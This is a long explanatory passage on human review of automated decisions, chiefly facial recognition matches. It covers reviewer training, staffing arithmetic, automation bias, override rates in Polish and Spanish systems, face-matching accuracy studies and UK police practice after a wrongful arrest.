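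### A plan for a control room

At a railway station, software might compare passengers' faces with a watchlist and raise an alarm when somebody steps onto the track. A reviewer in the control room checks each face match before staff approach the passenger, and also watches the camera feeds for people on the track. The reviewer can make a commission error by confirming a false match, or an omission error by overlooking a person on the track because no alarm sounded. The plan below prepares staff for both errors.

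| Element | Content | Evidence or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A face comparison test before appointment, repeated with new pictures for high scorers | Evidence for large, lasting differences between people; judgment on the cut-off |
| AI literacy, one hour | Thresholds, base rates, automation bias and unjustified distrust | Judgment; mixed evidence for short lessons on their own |
| System instruction, half a day | The station's own error rates, bad camera positions, difficult lighting, past mistakes | Mostly judgment; the cadets' results offer indirect support |
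| Error practice, two half-days | False matches and missed track alarms mixed with correct output, and feedback after every case | Evidence from small laboratory experiments; judgment on the number of cases |
| Pass test | New cases, with the software's answer on the screen | Judgment; evidence that attendance and confidence are poor substitutes |
| Refresher every three months | An hour of error practice with recent mistakes | Judgment; no evidence here on how quickly the effect fades |
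| Retraining after an update | Practice with any new kinds of error, then a new test | Indirect evidence that practice helps only with the errors practised |

The pass test needs enough wrong outputs to distinguish a good reviewer from a lucky one. Suppose it contains five false matches and candidates must catch at least four. Someone who catches 60% of false matches in the long run would have a 34% chance of passing. If there are 20 false matches and the pass mark is 17, that chance falls to about 1.6%. Someone who catches 90% would fail the longer test 13% of the time, so it is reasonable to allow a second attempt with different pictures. These figures assume all the cases are equally difficult.

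A pass mark of 17 out of 20 (85%) is demanding but realistic, at least for clear pictures, because the Sydney passport officers rejected 86% of wrong photographs when they met people face to face. The test should also include 20 correct matches with their own pass mark, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. A separate set of video clips should show people stepping onto the track without an alarm.

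Candidates expect mistakes in a test, so they will probably be more alert than on an ordinary shift. Test cases planted in their normal work can show whether they stay alert.

Reviewers should be retrained after any change that could alter the system's mistakes, such as a new matching model, a different threshold or new cameras. A new date format on the screen would not require retraining. Before the change takes effect, the station can run the old and new versions on the same stored recordings and compare their errors. If, for example, the new version mixes up people wearing face masks and the old one did not, every reviewer should practise on masked faces and retake that part of the test. Until each reviewer passes, a second person can check their matches.

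Some failures will need a remedy other than more training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. If one reviewer repeatedly fails on cases that colleagues find easy, the station should train or reassign that person. If most reviewers fail on the same cases, the pictures on the screen may be too small, or the supervisor may be allowing too little time to look at them.

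## The authority, time and information a reviewer needs

A reviewer who is good at the task and knows how the software fails may still let a wrong output through if the employer penalises disagreement, allows two minutes for a case that needs twelve, or shows the reviewer only a score. More training does not fix these problems. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of job centres in Poland, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on machines and neglected those people's working conditions.

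### Authority to disagree

Overruling the profiling algorithm took advisers in Polish job centres extra work and carried some risk, even where managers allowed it. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software recorded every change, and the adviser was supposed to type in a justification. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. That fear was reasonable, because a wrong change would be the adviser's own mistake and they could no longer blame the computer.

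A British immigration tool reportedly has a similar imbalance. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases staff should act on next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the internal documents. In October 2024, its *Automating the hostile environment* reported that officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. They also had less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

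The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on whether the Home Office had to release more of the documents, includes the ministry's account. The Home Office said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept. It added that an accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in a separate case system, and that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted this description, but it was ruling on disclosure and did not examine how carefully officials review recommendations.

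These two accounts are compatible, because an official can be free to reject a recommendation, and even encouraged to do so, and still find it quicker to accept when there is a backlog. Asking officials why they reject recommendations is sensible, because their reasons help the organisation find faults in the software, but asking for reasons only for rejections makes accepting easier. Lawyers for migrants, quoted by Privacy International, say that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without recording any reason, which leaves little to examine if the migrant later objects. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove the imbalance, although staff would need time to write it.

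### Time for each case

A simple calculation shows whether an organisation has enough reviewers:

reviewers needed = (cases per day × minutes per proper review) ÷ minutes each reviewer has for reviewing per day

A hypothetical benefits office uses software that makes 600 recommendations a day. A proper review takes 12 minutes, and each reviewer has 360 minutes a day for reviews after breaks, meetings and training. The office needs 600 × 12 ÷ 360 = 20 reviewers. If each is away for 15% of working days, it has to employ about 24 to have 20 at work.

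Suppose the office assigns four reviewers. They have 2.4 minutes per case, a fifth of the time a proper review takes. They could instead review 120 cases properly and approve the other 480 unread. Either way, the office can truthfully say that a person approves every decision.

The table compares the options, assuming that staff would need 15 minutes to decide a case without the software and that 150 of the 600 recommendations are refusals.

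| Arrangement | Staff needed each day | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide every case without software | 25 | 15 minutes |
| Staff review every recommendation properly | 20 | 12 minutes |
| Four reviewers share all the recommendations | 4 | 2.4 minutes |
| Staff review only the proposed refusals | 5 | 12 minutes per refusal, none per approval |

With proper review, the software saves the work of five people. With only four reviewers, it appears to save the work of 21, but proper review would need 16 more reviewers. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, discusses this problem as the "verification-value paradox", in which checking a system's output can take as much time as the system was supposed to save, or more. An organisation should therefore do this calculation before it buys the software, in case the purchase isn't worthwhile.

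The result depends heavily on the number of minutes allowed per review, and a manager can make staffing look adequate by choosing a smaller number. It is better to measure how long experienced staff take to reach sound decisions on a sample of cases, with all the evidence in front of them. The time needed will vary with the task. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows somebody driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

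Paperwork for rejections also takes time. A reviewer with 12 minutes per case can handle 30 cases a day. If they reject three, explaining each for 15 minutes takes 45 minutes, enough for almost four more reviews. In the office with four reviewers, one explanation takes as long as six ordinary cases. A reviewer with a daily target has to make up that time by reading the other cases faster or rejecting fewer.

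Targets can undermine review even when there are enough staff. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

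If an organisation cannot review everything, it should decide openly what to leave out, because otherwise each reviewer will decide alone. The experts who checked AI-graded exam answers for Faas and colleagues each made their own choice. Some looked for points the AI system was likely to have awarded wrongly, some concentrated on borderline grades, and others chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The first two approaches are defensible, but the third leaves the difficult answers unchecked.

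Checking a sample of cases afterwards costs less than reviewing every case, but people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

### Evidence as well as a score

A reviewer can learn from a fraud score of 82 out of 100 that the software found a claim suspicious, but not whether the tax record behind the score belongs to the right person. Privacy International reports that immigration records have listed thousands of people with an incorrect name, photograph or immigration status. An official who sees only a recommendation based on such a record cannot discover the mistake. Seeing the record itself may not help either, so the official needs a separate source, such as the original document or a conversation with the person.

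The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes. Organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator cannot repeat the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

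A reviewer is better able to question a system's output when the reviewer knows something the system does not. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be abused again. An officer asks the victim a series of questions and enters her answers, and the program calculates a score. The officer may notice that she seems frightened and is playing down what happened, which the recorded answers might not show. A colleague who received only the score would have much less reason to question it.

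Software can also display an explanation of its output, but the reviewer still needs evidence about the case. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation. The EDPS also cites research showing that explanations can reduce overreliance if the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it. For example, "High risk because of two missed appointments" is helpful if the reviewer can open the calendar and find out whether the claimant was in hospital.

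### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the easiest figure for organisations to extract from their records, and in public administration it is often very low. According to AlgorithmWatch, early statistics on Poland's profiling system, introduced in 2014, showed that staff changed just under 1 in 100 results. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that a 2014 study found officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Privacy International gives no rate for the Home Office's tool.

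The Spanish figure of 95% also appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021. Officials quoted in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) gave the same figure. These may be separate measurements that agree, or they may repeat a single measurement that is now twelve years old.

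Eticas concludes that officers are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it and that it reduces the bias in their own judgements. Either accurate scores or inattentive officers could produce a 95% acceptance rate.

The outcomes also don't show whether officers were right to leave the scores unchanged. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had been scored as at negligible or low risk. If most women in the system have low scores, many of the killings will be in that group even when the scores rank risk fairly well. About 14% of the women scored as at low risk reported further harm, but some harm is to be expected in that group even if the scores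 are correct. To judge the officers, we would need to know how often they had evidence of greater danger and left the score unchanged. In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme after questions about its effectiveness, as The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported.

An override rate is more informative alongside an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If reviewers change a share *r* of outputs and a share *e* of outputs are wrong, they can have corrected at most *r*/*e* of the errors. Suppose the Polish algorithm put 10% of people in the wrong category. With an override rate of 1%, advisers could have corrected at most a tenth of the mistakes. If the algorithm was wrong about only 1% of people, they could have corrected every mistake. These are upper limits because some of the advisers'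 changes may have been wrong.

Other evidence from Poland suggests that the low override rate did not reflect confidence in the system. AlgorithmWatch cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff said they lacked time to consider results in detail. The official rate may also have missed some disagreement. Advisers had to match a person's account of their main obstacle to work with one of 22 set answers, so an adviser who expected a bad result could have avoided an override by choosing a different answer. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against it.

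### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS paper of September 2025 sets out twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. The first two are about the technology, the next seven about how people and machines interact, and the last three about people's behaviour. The right-hand column gives the paper's reasons or examples.

| Mistaken assumption | What can happen |
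|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A system may be highly uncertain and have no mechanism for handing over |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | People treat the system's suggestion as the work of an expert |
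| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, made the final custody decisions but often followed a program's risk score |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change its use |
| People and machines work better together | Slow human decisions can combine with inflexible software |
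| Operators have suitable means to override the system | The controls may be unclear or too slow in an emergency |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A coherent explanation can make a wrong output more convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Doctors often lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's cancer treatment software |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police reportedly lacked training in how to use a risk score |
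| Operators are able to do the task | The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were overwhelmed when the autopilot disengaged in 2009 |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked towards targets for the number of notices |

Many of the examples come from press reports and single cases, so they show that each assumption can fail but not how often it does. The list, particularly the ninth assumption, is still a useful check on a proposed oversight plan. An organisation that counts on reviewers to catch a system's errors has less reason to test the system before using it. Those reviewers then face more errors than if someone had fixed the system first.

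### When the nearest person takes the blame

Reviewers without authority, time or information may still have to answer for the result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this role after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest the controls of an automated system takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

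*Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column, lists among her cases the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Air France pilots and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Crash investigators found that her distraction stopped her from reacting in time, but also that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was paying attention.

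The Uber case supports Elish only in part. The driver could have watched the road, so it was fair to hold her responsible for not doing so. But Uber had given her a monotonous job in which people predictably lose attention, and punishing her alone would have left the next driver in the same position. When an operator misses an alert, the EDPS suggests examining the procedures and asking why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts, instead of asking why the operator failed to intervene.

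Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a legal requirement for human oversight can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm, because a person was officially in charge. He would require agencies to first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain democratic approval. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" when it reassures the public without any evidence that the human has an effect.

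Somebody should still be personally responsible. Mackenzie-Gray Scott points out that people can give reasons for their decisions and understand information in context, and that this creates trust between officials and those affected. When people do the work, an organisation can also establish who assigned a task to whom, and why. If no named person is responsible, the office may tell a claimant who loses a benefit that the software made the decision, while the supplier says that the office chose to use it. Having to explain a decision can also give reviewers a reason to look at the evidence.

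Elish's argument and this one are compatible if each person answers for what they control. In the benefits office, a reviewer with 12 minutes and the full file can fairly answer for missing an obvious error. If the reviewer had only 2.4 minutes, the manager who assigned four people to the work of twenty should answer for it. The senior official who approved the software should answer for using it without evidence that the review worked, and the supplier should answer for any known fault it did not disclose. Recording who is responsible for what before the system is used would give the manager a strong reason to do the staffing calculation honestly.

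## How accurately people check facial recognition matches

A reviewer with the authority, time and information to reject a match may still be unable to see that the two faces belong to different people. People are much worse at comparing strangers' faces than at recognising someone they know. According to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, error rates of 10–20% are common even in ideal conditions, including among people who compare faces for a living.

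### What the reviewer sees

Facial recognition software calculates a similarity score for each pair of faces it compares, but this score is not the probability that the faces belong to the same person.

The organisation's settings determine which faces the reviewer sees. In live facial recognition, the reviewer usually sees one pair at a time, and only pairs that score above the threshold. Other systems rank the whole database and show the reviewer a list of the highest-scoring candidates. The National Physical Laboratory explains in a report on police searches (NPL, 2025) that the length of this list is also a setting. Without a threshold, the list always contains faces, even if the person being searched for is not in the database, so the reviewer must be able to answer "none of these".

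A reviewer who checks a list of faces, rather than a single pair, can also pick the wrong face when the right one is on the list.

### Why candidate lists are hard

The software fills the list with the people who look most like the person in the search image, so even the wrong matches are plausible. A larger database is likely to contain more convincing lookalikes. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like a passport applicant to fool a reviewer. A database of 1,000 people probably contains nobody like that, but a database of a million contains about ten, more than enough to fill a list of eight.

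*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* describes a test based on the Australian passport office's search for people who apply under a false name. Participants saw an applicant's photograph and eight faces that the software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, the researchers had replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

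| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners, who investigate suspected fraud | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers, who check such lists every day | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "not on the list" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers, without catching anyone. The examiners overlooked the applicant about as often as the others did but picked the wrong person less often. There were only seven examiners, and it is unclear whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability explains the difference. Individual staff scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

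Some of the difficulty came from ageing, since the applicant's two photographs were often many years apart. But ageing can't explain why people also did badly on lists that didn't include the applicant. In an earlier experiment, where people rather than software chose the look-alikes from a much smaller collection, the error rate was about 30%. The researchers therefore blame the software's ability to find strangers who look very much like the applicant.

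Some people check matches more accurately than others. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, scored 76% on a test of this kind, compared with 46% for students.

Giving reviewers a longer list of possible matches can make them less accurate. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Australian government face examiners worked with lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. With longer lists, the examiners found the right person less often and raised more false alarms. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains more look-alikes for the reviewer to reject.

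### How the software's answer influences the reviewer

An alert is a claim that two faces match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect of such a claim in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which was supposedly the decision of a computer or another human. The labels were right for half the pairs. The results cover 343 people and exclude 33 others who failed to sort pairs of celebrities correctly.

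| Label | False matches accepted | Correct matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The label changed how much resemblance people required before they answered "same person", but it did not make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. Urging people to look harder may therefore not correct the effect, because someone can look carefully and still apply a lower standard.

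On these figures, the automation bias is six percentage points (25% minus 19%). This estimate is rough because the two figures' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The evidence for a difference between the two labels is much stronger.

The effect may be larger on the street. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people rely on the software more when they are in a hurry. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people followed on-screen labels despite being told to ignore them. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the software influenced people more when the faces in the pictures were masked. When part of a face is hidden, reviewers have less evidence with which to check the software's answer.

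### Better software leaves harder mistakes

The software has become much better since the Australian passport experiment. The program used in that experiment put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time in a test with 1.6 million police photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2018) reported that the share of searches that failed to return the right person fell from 5% in 2010 and 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. By 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a false positive rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). NIST's tests now include a search among 12 million people, and the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had come first in that test.

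In a report on its earlier tests, NIST (2019) noted that for at least 5% of images, the software's scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide.

Better software leaves reviewers fewer mistakes to catch, but those mistakes are harder to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, ran four current commercial algorithms on about nine million pairs of faces and collected the pairs of different people that the algorithms rated most alike. They sorted these pairs by how strict a threshold would have to be to exclude them, then showed them to 801 untrained volunteers without revealing the algorithm's decision. Each volunteer judged nine pairs of different people and three of the same person.

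| How often the algorithm wrongly matches two strangers at this setting | False matches that volunteers accepted |
|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 comparisons | 8.5% |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | About 10% |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |

A stricter threshold removes the least convincing false matches first, so those that remain are the closest look-alikes. Untrained volunteers still caught almost four fifths of these false matches, but they also rejected a third of the correct ones.

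Several features of the experiment affect these figures. The researchers chose the hardest pairs at each level, so volunteers might do better on typical false matches. But the photographs were sharper and better lit than most police images, and nobody told the volunteers that an algorithm had declared a match. Since most pairs showed different people, volunteers may also have become too ready to answer "different".

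The choice of algorithm mattered too, even though all four were about equally accurate. At the strictest level, volunteers accepted roughly 17% of the false matches from two algorithms and 29% from another. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider both how many mistakes an algorithm makes and how well human reviewers can catch them. This is sensible, but each of these percentages rests on only three pairs of faces, so a buyer would need a much larger test before preferring one product.

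### From many false alerts to a rare one

If cameras scan 100,000 faces, ten of which belong to wanted people, and the software recognises 90% of the ten, it raises nine correct alerts. The reviewer also receives about 100 false alerts if the software wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, but only about one if it wrongly flags 0.001%.

In the lower half of the table, the reviewer makes errors at the same rates as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers, who were wrong on 33% of correct matches and on 8.5% or 21% of false ones.

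| | False alert rate of 0.1% | False alert rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts | 100 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 90% |
| False alerts the reviewer rejects | 91.5 | 0.8 |
| False alerts the reviewer accepts | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct alerts the reviewer rejects | 3 | 3 |

At the higher false alert rate, most alerts are wrong, and the reviewer soon learns to expect this. Without the check, the police would stop about 100 innocent people. At the lower rate, a reviewer who accepts every alert is right nine times out of ten. The reviewer now has to notice the one wrong alert, which probably shows a closer resemblance than most of the 100 false alerts did.

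The public is much better off at the lower rate, because officers stop far fewer innocent people. But the reviewer now prevents less than one wrongful stop and lets three wanted people go. On these figures, the review is worth having only if stopping an innocent person is at least about four times as bad as missing a wanted one. That may well be true of an arrest, but it is less obvious for a short conversation. The review would be easier to justify if reviewers recognised more of the correct matches.

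The example assumes that the software still finds nine of the ten wanted people at the lower false alert rate. This requires better software, because raising the threshold on the same software would make it miss some of the nine.

The tests by Edakoth and colleagues may also overstate how accurately reviewers check matches. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, a false alert rate of 0.1% per passer-by means about one false match in ten million comparisons, which is already stricter than any setting in the tests. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse at such settings.

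People are also worse at noticing errors when errors are rare. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* cites laboratory work on photo ID checks in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched, the same share as in the second column. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* adds that people get considerably worse at spotting mismatches over a single long session. Software can help with rare mismatches, for instance by warning a border guard that a traveller does not resemble the passport photograph, but it cannot give that warning when the software itself made the false match.

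### Combining a person's judgement with the algorithm's

The strongest evidence that people and algorithms can do better together comes from *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). In the study, 184 people each rated 20 very difficult pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale from "different people" to "same person". The professionals and super-recognisers had three months, because forensic examiners may spend days or weeks on one comparison.

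The study measures accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that someone rates a random pair showing the same person higher than a random pair showing different people, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Person or algorithm | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
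| Facial reviewers, who are trained for faster checks | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |
| One facial examiner combined with the best algorithm | 1.00 |

An examiner combined with the best algorithm also did better than two examiners combined. The researchers' explanation is that people and algorithms have different strengths and weaknesses, so one can make up for the other's mistakes. A perfect median is impressive on 20 pairs that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, but it does not mean that the combination never errs.

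This result does not show that an officer who reviews alerts will improve on the software, because the examiners never saw the algorithm's answer. The researchers averaged each examiner's rating with the algorithm's score, after converting the score to the same scale. According to NIST, nobody was using this combination in real cases when the results came out. Usually, a person sees the software's answer and then decides. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes experiments in which people with this kind of help did better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. The people with help followed some of the algorithm's errors and overruled some of its correct answers.

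Averaging the reviewer's rating with the algorithm's score would also be less useful for checking alerts, because reviewers only see alerts that already have a high score. Counting that score again would mostly push the result towards a match. A score from a different algorithm would add more information, provided that the second algorithm did not confuse the same people.

Even averaging people's ratings with an algorithm's does not always help. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged each of 73 people's ratings with those of an algorithm that had an AUC of 0.947. For 18 people, the combination was less accurate than the algorithm alone. People whose AUC was up to about 0.09 below the algorithm's generally improved the result, so someone with an AUC of 0.86 could still help. Most people further below made it worse.

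When the researchers replaced the weakest people's combinations with the algorithm's answer alone, average accuracy rose only from 0.962 to 0.969. The larger benefit was that no result fell below the algorithm's own, whereas the worst combination had scored 0.874. In a second test, with different pictures and a newer algorithm, the largest useful gap was about 0.19. An organisation therefore has to test its own reviewers with its own software rather than borrow a cut-off from this study. The researchers also chose each cut-off from the same results they used to measure its benefit, so the benefit would probably be somewhat smaller with new people.

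### When a second reviewer helps

Averaging two people's ratings likewise helped most when they were about equally good. If one was much weaker, the average could be less accurate than the better person's ratings alone. In the 2018 study, combining examiners' ratings produced a large gain, and the median score reached 1.00 with four examiners. Combining ten students' ratings produced a score of only 0.88, lower than that of a typical examiner working alone.

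In all these combinations, people judged the faces separately. A second reviewer who already knows the first one's verdict may be influenced by it. When Howard and colleagues attributed the labels to a computer, changing "different people" to "same person" raised the acceptance of false matches by 8.7 percentage points. The increase was nearly the same (8.3 points) when they attributed the labels to a human, although more of the volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%).

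This is a reason for the two people who check a match under the EU's two-person rule to do so "separately", as the rule says. In British police searches of recorded images, a trained operator confirms a match before an investigating officer reviews it, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The officer may therefore start the review knowing that the software found the match and a colleague confirmed it.

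Working separately helps much less if both reviewers find the same faces confusing. If two reviewers each accept 21% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false match only 4.4% of the time. Suppose instead one false match in five is a close look-alike that fools each reviewer 85% of the time, while the rest fool each reviewer 5% of the time. Each reviewer still accepts 21% overall, but both now accept 14.7%. The second reviewer removes less than a third of the first reviewer's errors, compared with almost four fifths when their errors are independent.

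Strict thresholds and large databases make the second case more likely, because they leave mostly close look-alikes. Argueta and colleagues found a similar problem with witnesses, whom police may ask to confirm a suspect found through facial recognition. In their experiment, 104 students memorised a man's face by sorting photographs and then looked for him among six pictures. Most of these line-ups excluded him and included the stranger whom the software ranked as most similar to him.

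Students wrongly picked this look-alike in 8% of line-ups when the software had searched 500 images for him, and in 20% when it had searched about 24,000. The experiment used only eight target faces and replaced two of them before testing the largest collection, so the exact increase is uncertain. But police databases can hold millions of images and may contain closer look-alikes.

A witness who picks the software's candidate may seem to independently confirm the match while responding to the same resemblance the software found. A second check is more useful if it uses evidence the first did not. A reviewer might look for a scar or tattoo that the software ignored, or find out whether the suspect was in another city at the time.

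## From facial recognition match to arrest: how police review works in practice

British police are supposed to look for separate evidence before they act on a match from a stored image. The Home Office describes the steps for the Police National Database, where forces can search about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a phone or a dashcam. The software returns similar faces, and a trained operator reviews them before an investigating officer does. Even a match that both accept is only intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up.

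### From a stored image to an arrest

On 8 January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. According to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, he had never visited the city and lived 100 miles away in Southampton. Facial recognition software had matched him with CCTV footage of another man. Choudhury said the man was noticeably younger and shared little with him except curly hair. Officers kept him in custody for almost ten hours and released him at 2am.

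His solicitor, Gould (2026), lists several warning signs in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Choudhury's photograph was more than four years older than the crime, so the operator had to allow for ageing. He had no convictions, and the police had his picture only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Gould is not neutral, since he represents Choudhury in a claim for damages that includes false imprisonment and a breach of equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. But the date of a photograph and a suspect's home address are easy to look up. The distance between Choudhury's home and the burglary was a good reason to find out where he had been that day before arresting him, though it did not clear him, since burglars do travel.

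The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, found similar weaknesses elsewhere. Its report of 11 November 2026 covers searches of stored images by police forces and the National Crime Agency. They ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, gives the inspectors' main findings. The table lists these findings beside the checks that should happen at each stage, and Choudhury's case fills one gap.

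| Stage | What somebody should check | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The picture shows one face clearly enough to search | Users uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces |
| Search | The database holds only photographs that the police may keep | Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted |
| Trained operator | One of the returned faces really is the person in the picture | An operator apparently accepted Choudhury's old photograph |
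| Investigating officer | The match holds up on a second look, and is only a lead | Some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence |
| Further evidence | Something else connects the person with the crime | Some investigators made too few enquiries before acting |
| Arrest | All the evidence together justifies it | In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the match and acted inappropriately |

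The most worrying failure is that some investigating officers thought a match was evidence. An officer who thinks this has little reason to look for more evidence, which undermines the stages that follow. This should also be the easiest failure to correct. Comparing two strangers' faces is hard even for people with years of practice, but officers can quickly learn that a match is only a lead. Some investigators had not learned this, which suggests that forces train the operators but neglect the people who receive their results.

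Pete Fussey, a criminologist who used to advise the police on facial recognition, told the Guardian that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet the inspectors gave examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without question. By the time a suggestion reaches an investigator, an operator has usually endorsed it, which makes it harder to doubt.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, reached compatible conclusions in its audits. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the regulator audited five forces and found better compliance for live cameras than for searches of stored images. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the results, published on 18 August 2026, as a mixed picture. Areas needing improvement included senior oversight, training,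 role definitions and record-keeping.

One likely reason for the difference is that live deployments are planned, authorised by a senior officer and visible to the public. Searching a stored image is routine desk work done by every force in the country, and the person whose photograph comes up usually knows nothing about it. The ICO audited compliance with data protection law, so a force could do well and still have operators who confirm many wrong matches.

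It is hard to find out how many of the software's suggested matches police operators confirm. The closest available figures are in the Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment*. In the first half of 2025, the force ran 7,745 searches of stored images and passed 3,147 matches to investigating officers, or about 41 for every 100 searches. For sexual offences the figure was 32 per 100. Operators therefore do not send everything on. But these figures do not include how many candidates the software offered or how many of the 3,147 matches were correct, and both numbers are needed to work out how good the operators' check is.

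### Who appears in the wrong matches

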